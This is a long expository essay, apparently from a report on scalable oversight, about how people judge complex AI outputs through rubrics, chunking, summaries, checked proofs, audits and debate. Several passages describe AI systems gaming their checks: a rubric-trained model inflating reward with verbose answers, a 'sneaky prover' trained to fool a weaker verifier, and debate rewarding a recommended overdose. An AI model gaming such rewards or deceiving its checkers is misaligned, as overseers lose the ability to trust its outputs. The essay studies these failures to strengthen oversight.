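People agree more when they judge small pieces. In *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), three people scored each of 120 summaries of stories and medical articles as a whole for faithfulness to its source, and three people marked each clause as faithful or not. On a 100-point scale, the average standard deviation between raters was 14.0 points for whole summaries and 7.8 for scores averaged from the clause marks. For the stories alone, the figures were 18.5 and 6.8.

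Averaging probably explains part of this fall, because random mistakes on individual clauses partly cancel out. Marking clauses gave a steadier score, but both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), two people labelled the same 240 AI-written narratives about bushfires. They agreed every time on whether a narrative explicitly said that police had arrested people for arson, but only 52.5% of the time on the broader question of whether it was responsive.

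Narrow questions aren't always easy, though. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two experts who checked single facts against a long medical review agreed on 69% of them. They agreed on 83% when they checked facts from the review against the AI's conclusion. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, three sets of labels agreed on 94% of a sample of claims, but the second and third checkers received the passage that the first had relied on. Much of the work in judging a claim seems to be finding the evidence, and checkers still have to do that after an answer is split into claims.

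Some small questions also need judgement. *MeditronFO* (2026) measures how well physicians agree with one another on whether an answer meets a single HealthBench criterion. Their macro F1 score was 0.672, where perfect agreement is 1 and random judgements score about 0.5 at most. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), HealthBench's AI grader scored 0.709 against physicians. The grader agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another, but that level of agreement is not very high.

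A designer can't assume that judgements of the parts will add up to what a person would say about the whole. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared human scores for whole essays with separate human scores for qualities such as ideas and organisation. By the separate scores, they counted one essay as better than another only if it scored at least as high on every quality and higher on at least one. The rank correlations between the two methods were 0.59, 0.66 and 0.68 for three essay topics. Different people gave the two kinds of score, and the criteria only partly overlapped, so these results don't show which method is better.

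Huynh and colleagues also tested different ways of asking the questions, though with AI graders. When GPT-4o judged whether responses followed instructions, its scores had a correlation of 0.54 with human scores if it answered one overall question. The correlation was 0.46 if it answered a list of yes/no questions separately, but only 0.17 if it answered them all together. The researchers suspect that an early impression influences the later answers. Human raters are prone to the same bias, so there is a case for giving subquestions to different people or at least spacing them out.

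*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of rubrics against overall expert judgement. The researchers varied the instructions they gave Claude Opus 4.6 to produce responses at three levels of quality for 30 legal tasks. Fifty-one practising lawyers then scored some responses with expert-written rubrics and compared others in pairs. The lawyers favoured the better response in 66.9% of comparisons, whereas rubric scores put it ahead only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Scoring a response with a rubric also took longer, at a median of 4.7 minutes against 1.9 for a comparison.

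This result counts against those rubrics, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of decomposition. Lawyers with a rubric scored one response at a time, while the others compared two side by side, which people generally find easier. The better responses also tended to be longer. When the researchers reversed which response was longer, they estimated that length could account for about 66% of the side-by-side lawyers' advantage over chance. If that share held for all the comparisons, those lawyers would have been right about 56% of the time without the effect of length, barely above the rubrics' accuracy.

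Answers to smaller questions can also inform an overall judgement without replacing it. In *ResearchQA* (2025), AI judges predicted which of two answers experts would prefer, and did modestly better when they used a rubric to inform their comparison of the whole answers. For the best model, the gap between its agreement with experts and experts' agreement with one another narrowed from 12.7% to 9.6%.

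### What a sum leaves out

Rule 3 of the software-change case shows that adding up points for separate facts can miss how those facts combine. The change is safe if the program closes as many connections as it opens, so A + B must equal C + D. Each of the four facts is easy to check, and a rubric could give each one its own points. But knowing any one fact alone doesn't change the probability that the change is safe, so someone who set the points by looking at each fact separately would set them all to zero.

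Better weights help a little. Rejecting every change gives the right verdict in 10 of the 16 cases, and the best weighted sum with a pass mark gives it in 12. One such sum gives 3 points for A, 1 each for C and D and −1 for B, and passes any change with 4 or more. It accepts three of the six safe changes and one unsafe one. No choice of points does better, because points that make closing a connection count in favour of safety when two are open also make it count in favour when none is.

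The facts are enough to judge the change, however. The change is safe when the number of connections closed minus the number opened is exactly zero. The harm comes from treating a higher difference as better, because an AI system rewarded that way would learn to close connections that nobody had opened.

Something similar happens in training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small language model on medical questions, using a rubric's weighted sum as the reward. The model's score on criteria of the kind it was trained on rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria, which physicians wrote about whether an answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral to a doctor in verbose text.

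Summing the scores rewarded answers that named relevant items without discussing them. When the researchers edited answers from the untrained model, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. *Rubrics as Rewards* defines an "essential" criterion as one whose omission invalidates the response, but in a weighted sum an answer can miss such a criterion and make up the points on others.

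The researchers then kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how they combined the criteria. They recovered a third of the loss by grouping the criteria and giving credit for a group only if all its criteria held, and nearly 40% by having the AI grader score the whole list at once. Their final method, which also cancels a group's credit for faults such as delaying urgent care, scored 36.8. That is still well below the untrained model's score, and an AI judge did the scoring, but the comparison shows that the same small questions can train better or worse behaviour depending on how researchers combine the answers.

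*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a stricter gate, under which an answer that fails one essential criterion, or only partly meets two, gets no credit for its other qualities. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces credit more gently. Suppose a grader is 90% sure that an answer uses evidence well but only 20% sure that its facts are right. In a plain sum, the use of evidence earns 0.9. If sound facts are a strong prerequisite, it earns 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2), or about 0.32, under the paper's method.

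With one small model, the average score over three benchmarks was 66.4 for the plain sum, 64.0 for a strict gate and 72.6 for the gradual discount. A strict gate probably does badly because one mistake about a prerequisite removes credit the answer deserved. But the gradual discount can only reduce the credit for a criterion. It can't turn a merit into a fault, as Rule 3 requires when the program closes a connection that was never open. Somebody has to write that combination into the rubric as a separate criterion.

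### How mistakes build up

Suppose a verdict rests on twenty necessary steps and judges get each one right 95% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they get all twenty right with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. For a 90% chance of getting them all right, they would need to get each step right 99.5% of the time.

How these errors affect the verdict depends on the rule for combining the judgements. If every step must pass, as in Ought's experiment, a sound argument is approved 36% of the time. An argument with one flawed step is approved only about 2% of the time, because the judges would have to miss the flaw and make no mistake on the other nineteen steps. An overseer who gets tired of seeing sound arguments rejected may lower the pass mark and lose the protection against flawed ones.

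Errors matter much less when the answers are added into a total score. With twenty criteria and the same judges, about one mark in twenty is wrong, which shifts the total only slightly. Krishna and colleagues found that marking a random half of each summary's clauses ranked the summaries in nearly the same order as marking all of them, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Catching a single fatal flaw therefore requires far more reliable answers than calculating an average grade.

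Repeating each judgement improves reliability somewhat. If three people judge each step and the majority decides, each step is right 99.3% of the time and all twenty are right 86% of the time. This takes three times as many judgements, and the figures still hold only if the judges make independent mistakes. In practice, their mistakes may have a common source. *SurveyLens* (2026) asked experts to compare AI-written literature surveys on separate qualities, and found signs that titles and headings had partly influenced their judgements of content. If the same headings mislead all three judges, a majority vote won't correct the mistake.

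Shared mistakes also make a total look more certain than it is. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each give evidence that a new AI system is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Suppose a safe system always passes the test in each paper, while an unsafe one passes each test a third of the time. If the tests are independent, an unsafe system passes all ten about one time in 59,000. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and would pass any system, an unsafe system passes them all at least 5% of the time. For someone who began with even odds, the chance that a system that passed all ten is unsafe is about 1 in 21.

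Checking the papers two at a time may not reveal the problem. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of results can depend on one another even when every pair looks independent, much as an overseer learns nothing from any three facts under Rule 2. An overseer could rely on a few key papers, but would then have to trust whoever chose them, possibly an AI system. Safety engineers sometimes draw a network showing which pieces of evidence depend on others, and Bowkis and colleagues think such techniques may help.

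They conclude that existing oversight methods lack a good way to recombine uncertain answers that depend on one another. They also doubt that every subquestion will be easy, since someone still has to judge how relevant an experiment is. These are arguments about future systems, and nobody has measured how large the error would be. They accept that splitting is useful whenever the subquestions are easier to judge than the original question.

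### When the plan needs to change

Someone who splits a judgement in advance can use only what they know at the time. People who organised paid work online met this problem before AI developers did. *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein, 2018) argues that fixed workflows constrain complex work. *Flash Organizations* (Valentine, Retelny and colleagues) argues that workflows made of tiny tasks suit only goals that are simple and modular enough to plan completely in advance. It proposes giving online workers roles, teams and a hierarchy so that they can adapt the plan as they go.

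Ought's experiment ran into a small version of this problem. The rules allowed rebuttals only as quotes. In the example of the film banned in China, no quote could directly state that the subclaims left out what the reviewer was glad about, so nobody could make that point in a rebuttal. Ought proposed letting people rebut with their own claims.

One reply from defenders of decomposition is to let the parts overlap, so that considerations which may interact appear together in at least one question. The overlap has to cover the whole interaction, so this works for John's and Mark's first three games, where the two smaller tables share the game, but not once Mark also plays soccer at the school.

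Another response is to assign someone to check interactions. Under Rule 3, that person would compare the two counts that others supply. In the dose example, someone can pick out every patient with more than one of the three problems, only 28 in a thousand at the rates assumed earlier, and send those cases to a specialist. But the designer has to know which combinations to look for, because ten considerations form 45 pairs and 120 trios, too many to check one by one for every output.

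A third reply is recursion, which means splitting any subquestion that is still too hard. People solve very complex problems alone by working through smaller questions over a long time. However, they remember their earlier answers and can rethink the plan in light of them, which a judge who sees only one piece cannot do. The number of judgements also grows fast. A question with five subquestions, each split into five and then into five again, requires 156 judgements, counting the ones that combine the answers. If each judgement is 95% reliable, all of them would be right about once in 3,000 attempts. Debate partly avoids this problem, because the debaters choose which branch the judge examines.

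Recursion also doesn't help with interactions between the main answers, because whoever combines those answers still has to relate them to one another, however finely the people below divide their questions. Recursion helps when a short answer can include everything the person above needs to know, as a count does under Rule 3.

### Signs that a split has failed

The people who answer the subquestions are often the first to notice a bad split. If they keep writing "it depends" or asking for facts that belong to someone else's question, the split has probably separated considerations that interact. A designer can check by changing a fact in one part and asking an expert whether the right answer to another part has changed. If it has, the two parts belong in the same question.

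The designer can also test the whole procedure on planted errors, such as the 25 mg overdose. If the procedure approves them, it misses the interaction, even if its average score is high.

Scores can also reveal problems with the criteria or how raters use them. Yang and colleagues compared responses of different quality one criterion at a time, and about three-quarters of the comparisons ended in ties. When criteria seldom separate better work from worse, the total score depends on a few items and on chance. Scores for supposedly separate qualities may also rise and fall together, which can mean that each rater formed one general impression and used it to score them all.

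If small changes to the pass mark change the verdict, as they did in Ought's case, the verdict is not reliable enough to approve anything important. In training, the clearest warning sign is that rubric scores rise while people who read the whole answers like them less. Developers will see this only if they collect some overall judgements throughout training that are not used in the reward.

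## Summarising groups of considerations as single units

Chunking makes a single step of a judgement easier by replacing several items with one, whereas decomposition adds steps. A doctor who calls a patient "frail" is chunking, because the word stands for age, weight, muscle strength and more, but takes up only one of the three to five places in working memory. However, the doctor can't see how the separate facts combine without going back to them.

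### Reading speed off a dial

Halford and colleagues separate chunks that merely help memory, such as the letters c, a and t forming "cat", from conceptual chunks. A conceptual chunk recodes a concept so that it has fewer variables, usually only one. They give three rules:

1. A chunk acts as a single item in a relation.
2. A person using the chunk can't represent relations among the items inside it.
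3. The person can still relate the chunk to other items or other chunks.

Their example is velocity, V = s/t, where s is distance and t is time. This relation has three variables, but a driver can read the velocity off a dial as a single number. That number is all the driver needs to compare the car's speed with the speed limit. But to work out how the speed would change if the same trip took longer, the driver has to go back to distance and time.

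People make mistakes when they treat a speed as a single unit and forget to go back to the distance and time it summarises. If a car covers 60 km at 40 km/h and another 60 km at 60 km/h, the first stretch takes an hour and a half and the second takes an hour, so the car covers 120 km in two and a half hours, an average of 48 km/h. Someone who thinks only about the two speeds will put the average at 50 km/h.

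A chunk can also contain other chunks. Acceleration is A = (V₂ − V₁)/t, which relates four variables if each velocity counts as one. Acceleration is then a single variable in F = MA, where F is force and M is mass. Written in full, the formula is F = M(s₂/t₂ − s₁/t₁)/t, which has seven variables. A student who learns the concepts in order never has to relate more than four at once.

Some chunks lose no information. If Jenny is the mother of Tom, Mary and Jill, and no other mother is in question, "Jenny's child" can replace the pair. For larger groups, Ashenhurst's test shows how many values a lossless summary needs. In the dose example, an overseer can replace the patient's weight, kidney function and other medication with one number, the highest safe dose, and compare the AI system's 25 mg with the true limit of 10 mg.

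Suppose the overseer uses the label "high risk" for anyone with at least two of the three problems. The label covers patients with limits of 70, 50, 50 and 10 mg. An overseer who remembers 50 mg as the usual limit for high-risk patients will approve the overdose. The same label may work well for deciding who should get a follow-up call. Whether a summary leaves out something important depends on the question people use it to answer, so a designer can't certify it for every use.

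### What chess masters know

Experts often seem to exceed the limit of four, and the usual explanation is that they remember larger chunks. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed positions from real games to a master, a good club player and a beginner for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly on the first attempt, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared. They concluded that the master was remembering familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns.

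Later work complicated this account. In 1976 Neil Charness found that skilled players still remembered positions well when they did another task before recalling them, which suggests that they quickly store the chunks in long-term memory. Fernand Gobet and Simon pooled further experiments in 1996 and found that stronger players keep a small advantage on random positions, perhaps because a few familiar patterns occur by chance. They also proposed that the most familiar chunks develop into templates, which have a fixed core and slots for the pieces that vary. Templates are a partial exception to the second rule, since an expert can still see what is in the slots.

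Skill also depends on more than remembering patterns. Dennis Holding and Robert Reynolds reported in 1982 that stronger chess players chose better moves in scrambled positions even though they remembered those positions no better than weaker players did. In unfamiliar cases, experts presumably rely partly on their skill at working things out step by step.

Chunks help much less with unfamiliar cases. Halford and colleagues say that people learn a chunk through experience in which the same elements always go together in the same way. The patterns in the cake problems were invented, so people had no learned chunks to use.

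An expert judging a new argument from an AI system is in much the same position. A pharmacist may recognise a dangerous pair of drugs at a glance, but has to work through a recommendation that rests on a newly discovered link among three drugs, as with any other unfamiliar relation. The expert may even do worse than a novice if the argument looks like a familiar one but differs in a single relation inside the chunk. The chess studies don't test this, so it is a risk to check for rather than an established effect.

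### Terms that an explanation defines

When overseers don't already have a chunk for a group of considerations, an AI system can offer one by defining a term. For example, an explanation might define "stable patient" once and then use the phrase in several rules. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* found that defining terms in this way slowed people down.

Participants used rules to decide what food or medicine would suit an imaginary alien. The rules contained one, three or five recurring conditions, which the researchers either defined under a name or wrote out in full wherever they applied. Each extra condition added about six seconds to the time people took to reach a correct answer, so going from one to five added more than 20 seconds. Lengthening the rules from two lines to ten added only eight or nine seconds. Naming the conditions also slowed people down,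 by about 13 seconds with medicines and 8 with food. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier study by the same group, also found that people were slower with named conditions and liked them less.

The researchers suggest that separate definitions may make an explanation harder to scan. Another likely reason is that every question concerned a new alien, so participants had no time to learn the terms. They had to find each definition, work out whether it applied and return to the rule. People need to use a name many times before it becomes a chunk, which they can treat as a single unit. It probably makes sense to define terms that overseers will see every day and to write one-off conditions out in full.

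None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they probably made up for the extra difficulty by taking longer. Raters who are paid by the item may not take that extra time.

Later work gives some reason to supply explanations anyway. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people working with a program that searches for good settings reported less mental demand when they got an explanation, whatever its format. But they were rating how hard the work felt, and people can feel at ease with an explanation whose errors they have missed.

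Rules that are easy to read one at a time can also be hard to combine. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) examines three methods that make a prediction by adding up the effects of many readable rules. Several rules often apply to the same case, sometimes with opposite effects. For example, one rule might raise a patient's risk score for being over 60, while another lowers it for being over 60 with normal blood pressure. Neither rule alone shows how the model scores patients over 60. The paper did not test readers, but its analysis of the rules shows how the effort saved by treating each rule as a single unit can return when a reader has to relate the rules to one another.

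### Summaries of summaries

A summary is a much larger chunk, and an overseer usually relies on it because reading the source would take too long. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) tested summarisation on whole novels, using versions of GPT-3 at OpenAI that could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. A program cut each novel into passages, and the model summarised each passage. It then summarised batches of those summaries, repeating the process until one summary of the whole book remained.

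Raters judged each summary only against the text the model had summarised, which was either a passage of the book or a set of lower-level summaries. They could therefore train the model without reading the books. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting the same feedback from people who read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per item.

Two people read each of 40 popular books and rated summaries of it out of 7. Over 15% of the best model's summaries scored 5 and over 5% scored 6, but their average was well below the average for human-written summaries. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than summaries at any single step, because errors built up from step to step.

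The person who rates the top summary can't notice that a lower one dropped an important fact, because they compare the top summary only with text that already lacks it. Summarising passages separately can also cause errors by removing context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand in a dance, and the model, which saw only that passage, wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Wu and colleagues also describe small signs of love or resentment scattered through a book, each too minor for a chapter summary even though together they form a main theme. How much each sign matters depends on the others, so the summaries remove this interaction before anyone can judge it.

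Newer models can read a whole novel at once, which should prevent some misreadings of this kind, but they still leave things out. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired people to check AI summaries of 26 recent novels they had already read. About 90% of the claims in the best model's summaries were faithful to the book. But readers often complained that summaries by every model omitted key events, details or themes, and even the strongest models gave the endings too much attention and the beginnings too little. Checking a summary claim by claim can't find these faults, because it only tests whether the claims that were included are accurate.

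In medical summaries written by AI, omissions may now be more common than invented statements. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI summaries of patient records in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 invented statements.

AI summaries also tend to drop the conditions under which a result holds. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific texts they came from. For medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries by human experts. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made broad conclusions more likely overall. The models are now old and differed greatly, and the measure was strict enough to count a change from "patients improved" to "patients improve" as a broader claim.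 Still, a missing condition is among the most serious omissions for an overseer, because it can hide an interaction. Shortening "the drug is safe in patients with healthy kidneys" to "the drug is safe" removes the interaction between the drug and kidney health.

### Training a system to write for a weaker checker

Developers can train an AI system to write arguments that people can check, instead of shortening the arguments. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows why this might be necessary. The researchers first rewarded a model only for getting grade-school maths problems right. Its answers improved, but its solutions became long and strange, and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

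The researchers then trained two models against each other. The verifier, about a thousandth the size of the other model, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The larger model, the prover, earned reward for solutions that convinced the verifier. These had to be correct when it played the helpful prover and wrong when it played the sneaky prover. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from the earlier rounds.

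Over the rounds, people got faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often right. But the prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. They suggest that a system could avoid this loss by first solving the problem in its own way and then writing a separate argument for the checker.

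The sneaky prover's errors became more subtle and people caught fewer of them, though this result comes from a pilot with design flaws. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller still, and when it was as large as the prover, people found the solutions hard to judge.

Grade-school problems mostly break down into steps that relate two or three numbers, so the experiment shows that training can make such steps easier to follow, but not that it can make four interacting considerations easier to judge together. The method also needed problems with known answers. Its verifier was a language model that a clever enough prover could fool, whereas mathematics offers a checker that is much harder to fool.

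### Proofs that a computer has checked

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write mathematical proofs. A small trusted program, the kernel, checks the proofs, so nobody needs to trust the proofs themselves (Freer and Subramanian, *Lean*, 2026). If the kernel accepts a proof, a judge can treat the whole argument as a single consideration, that the statement is true.

A theorem with a machine-checked proof replaces more detail with less loss than any other chunk. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. The theorem takes a couple of lines to state. A judge who only wants to know whether the theorem is true doesn't need the relations inside the proof, because Lean's kernel has checked all of them.

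The judge still has to know what the statement means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. It is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The equation is correct and the phrase "natural numbers" is the usual one, so readers will miss the mistake if they treat the phrase as a single unit and don't check what it includes and how that affects the equation.

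This slip is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement in Lean. A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse. Suppose a definition accidentally describes an object that can't exist, such as a number both above and below 40. Any claim about all such numbers is then provable, and the kernel will correctly accept the proof of a statement nobody meant.

In practice, what a proof establishes can differ from the claim people attach to it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only "comes with Lean code" could easily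 have assumed it did. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the Navier–Stokes result OpenAI published, along with a Lean version, was narrower than the announcement had suggested.

Reading the statement can itself be a huge task. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem, rests on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard library, and human experts have checked those definitions. An AI company, Axiom, announced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions needed to state the theorem are in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that the system had proved it.

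A successful proof is decent evidence against some errors in the definitions. If a definition replaced one of the groups on the theorem's list with something else, the true group would be missing, so the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But a definition that was too broad would make the theorem easier to prove, so a successful proof is little evidence against that kind of error. People therefore still have to read the definitions. This is one reason to take seriously the warning in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that a rushed effort to put all of mathematics into formal languages would probably do lasting damage.

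The kernel can have bugs too. After AI agents helped uncover several in 2026, Lean's creator responded with extra checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four that now come with Lean, including con-leche, which comes with a proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians ran it through con-leche, according to *Riemann con leche* (2026) by Breitner, who created the checker. Breitner had not seen an AI agent exploit a kernel bug unless someone asked it to. Since independent programs are unlikely to share a bug, an overseer now has better reason to trust the checking of a proof than the wording of its statement.

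For most judgements about AI outputs, the whole conclusion can't be proved, but sometimes part of it can. In the software example, a proof could show that a program always closes as many database connections as it opens. The overseer would no longer have to compare the counts, but would still have to decide whether equal counts are enough for safety. Equal counts wouldn't rule out a program that closes one connection twice and leaves another open.

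### Auditing a summary

The simplest audit is to compare some of the summaries with their sources. The auditor should choose them at random after the AI system has written them, so that the system can't take more care over the ones that will be checked. The auditor should read the source first and note which facts would affect the verdict, because a reader who starts with the summary tends to look only for support for its claims. If the summary rests on other summaries, the auditor should follow at least some branches down to the original text.

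If one summary in twenty omits something that would change the verdict, an auditor who opens 59 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of these. Auditors need a more targeted sample to find rare interactions. At the rates assumed earlier, they would have to open about 3,000 random summaries for a 95% chance of seeing a patient with all three problems that lower the safe dose. If they sampled only from patients with at least two of those problems, they would need to open 83.

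An auditor can also change a fact in the source, have the AI system summarise it again and check whether the summary changes when it should. The choice of case matters as much as the choice of fact. For a patient with no other problem, adding the second drug lowers the safe dose only from 100 mg to 90 mg, and a short summary might reasonably leave the drug out. For a patient with low weight and poor kidney function, adding the same drug lowers the safe dose from 50 mg to 10 mg. Testing only the first case would not show whether the summary also leaves the drug out when doing so could be fatal. The auditor should also rerun the summary without changing anything, to see how much it varies by chance.

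*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) automates a version of this test. It keeps the summary fixed, changes one fact in the source and measures how much the summary's probability under a language model falls. A large drop suggests that the summary depends on the fact. The test used 80 pairs of summaries, in which one summary included a given fact and the other omitted it. Given one summary of each kind, the best version of the method ranked the one with the omission as more suspicious 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the language model. The best text-only method did so 64% of the time. A simpler version of *COVERAGE-TRACE* scored 71% to 78%, but only about 60% after a correction for the effect of merely rewording the source. The method's score for a summary partly reflects wording, so it is better for choosing which summaries to check than for approving them.

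Both audits depend on somebody knowing which facts to look for, and a separate AI system can suggest some. Lin and colleagues trained a model on thousands of hospital records to predict which sentences a clinician would have included in a summary. Their system takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences for a new patient and reports any that the AI's summary doesn't cover. Two clinicians reviewed its top ten suggestions for each of 25 patients. On average, 5.6 suggestions per patient were meaningful omissions according to at least one of the clinicians, compared with 3.3 when a language model judged importance on its own. However, a system that learns from what clinicians usually write down may overlook a detail that matters only in a rare combination.

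An opposing AI system could look for those combinations directly, if developers reward it for finding omissions that would change the verdict. The overseer should ask it to point to the omitted passage in the source and to state what the verdict would be with that passage included. Otherwise it can overwhelm the overseer with real but trivial omissions, since every summary has many of them.

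## How debate narrows what a judge must decide

An AI system that reviews another system's work can raise more objections than an overseer can weigh together. In a debate, the reviewer has to choose one line of objection, and the judge decides the outcome on that alone.

### One path through a tree

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the basic game, in which two AI systems each state an answer and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. For example, if the question is where the judge should go on holiday, Alice might say Alaska and Bob might say Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind.

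The full case for Alaska or Bali branches like a tree, because every claim rests on further claims. A debate follows only one path through this tree, so the judge never hears that Bali has nicer beaches or that Alaska is pleasant in summer. If Alice argues for Alaska and then switches to Hawaii, she should lose, because she has admitted that Bob had a good answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. The best opening move depends on every possible continuation, but one game between strong players is evidence about which move is best, and even a novice can count the score at the end.

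Suppose an AI system's conclusion rests on three subclaims, each of these rests on three more, and so on for five levels. The bottom level then has 3⁵ = 243 small claims, with 121 links above them. A link is the step from three subclaims to the claim they support. A judge who checked everything would have to make 364 rulings. In a debate between Alice, who defends the conclusion, and Bob, who attacks it, Bob says which of the three subclaims is false and Alice defends it with three more. After five such choices, one small claim is left for the judge. If Bob thinks the subclaims are true but don't support the claim above them, he attacks the link, and the judge rules on that instead.

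A judge who is right about 95% of small claims therefore gives the right verdict in 95% of debates, provided the debaters have led the judge to the right claim. Leading the judge there is now the hard part. If one small claim is false and Bob picks the right branch 90% of the time at each step, he reaches the error in 59% of debates. If he has to guess, he reaches it in one debate out of 243. Irving and colleagues' proposal depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

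"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that received only six pixels of each picture. With random pixels, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a false digit in advance. A limited judge can thus do well even when a liar picks half the evidence, at least when the evidence can't be faked.

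### What the complexity result promises

Irving and colleagues also describe what debate could achieve in theory, using classes that group problems by difficulty. Their judge can make only quick checks, whose time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can settle only problems that are quick to solve. If one AI system supplies an answer with evidence, the judge can also settle problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as Latin square puzzles. With two debaters who play perfectly, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

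Counting prime numbers is one example. There are 78,498 primes below a million, with 41,538 in the lower half of the range and 36,960 in the upper half. If Alice says there are 78,499, her count for at least one half must be wrong. Bob says which half, Alice splits it in two and gives a count for each part, and they repeat this until a single number is left, after about 20 splits. At each split, the judge only has to check that two counts add up to a third, which is a ternary relation. At the end, the judge checks whether the remaining number is prime.

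The same method shortens a long chain of reasoning. Alice states the conclusion she had reached by the halfway point, and Bob chooses which half to dispute. Repeating this narrows a thousand steps to one in about ten choices.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how little of a debate the judge has to read. One debater, Alice, writes out every intermediate result of a computation built from steps with two inputs and one output. The other, Bob, points to one step, and the judge checks its output against its inputs. For a computation of a million steps, the judge reads about 20 binary digits to find the step and three more to check it. The judge therefore has to relate only three variables in the final ruling, however complex the whole computation is.

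These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge's quick checks are always right. Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

### The judge's load at each link

The theory assumes the judge can tell whether the subclaims support the claim above them. For a human judge, each of these inferences must therefore stay within the limit on relational complexity.

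Debate can help with this, as Rule 4 of the software-change case shows. B selects the new or the old list, C and D say whether the outsider is on each, and A reverses the result, so the verdict depends on four facts. Alice could set out her reasoning in four steps:

1. The program checks the new list and the outsider is on it (from B and C).
2. The program checks the old list and the outsider is on it (from B and D).
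3. The outsider is on the selected list if either of these is true.
4. The change is safe if exactly one of two things is true: the outsider is on the selected list, or A is "yes".

If Alice gets any step wrong, Bob points to it, and the judge relates three variables instead of five.

However, somebody still has to confirm that the four steps amount to the rule. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people can easily verify whether a proposed breakdown is valid. In its version of debate, everyone agrees in advance how the answers to subclaims combine, and a debater whose breakdown is found invalid loses immediately.

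Suppose Alice argues that 25 mg of a drug is safe for a patient, given the patient's age, weight, kidney function, liver function and other medication. Bob accepts all five facts, so they have nothing further down the tree to dispute and disagree only about the link, which relates six variables including the verdict. With five interacting factors, the judge may only be guessing, as the experienced readers of graphs were. A judge who resorts to checking the facts in pairs will always approve the kind of overdose described earlier, and training will reward Alice for recommending it.

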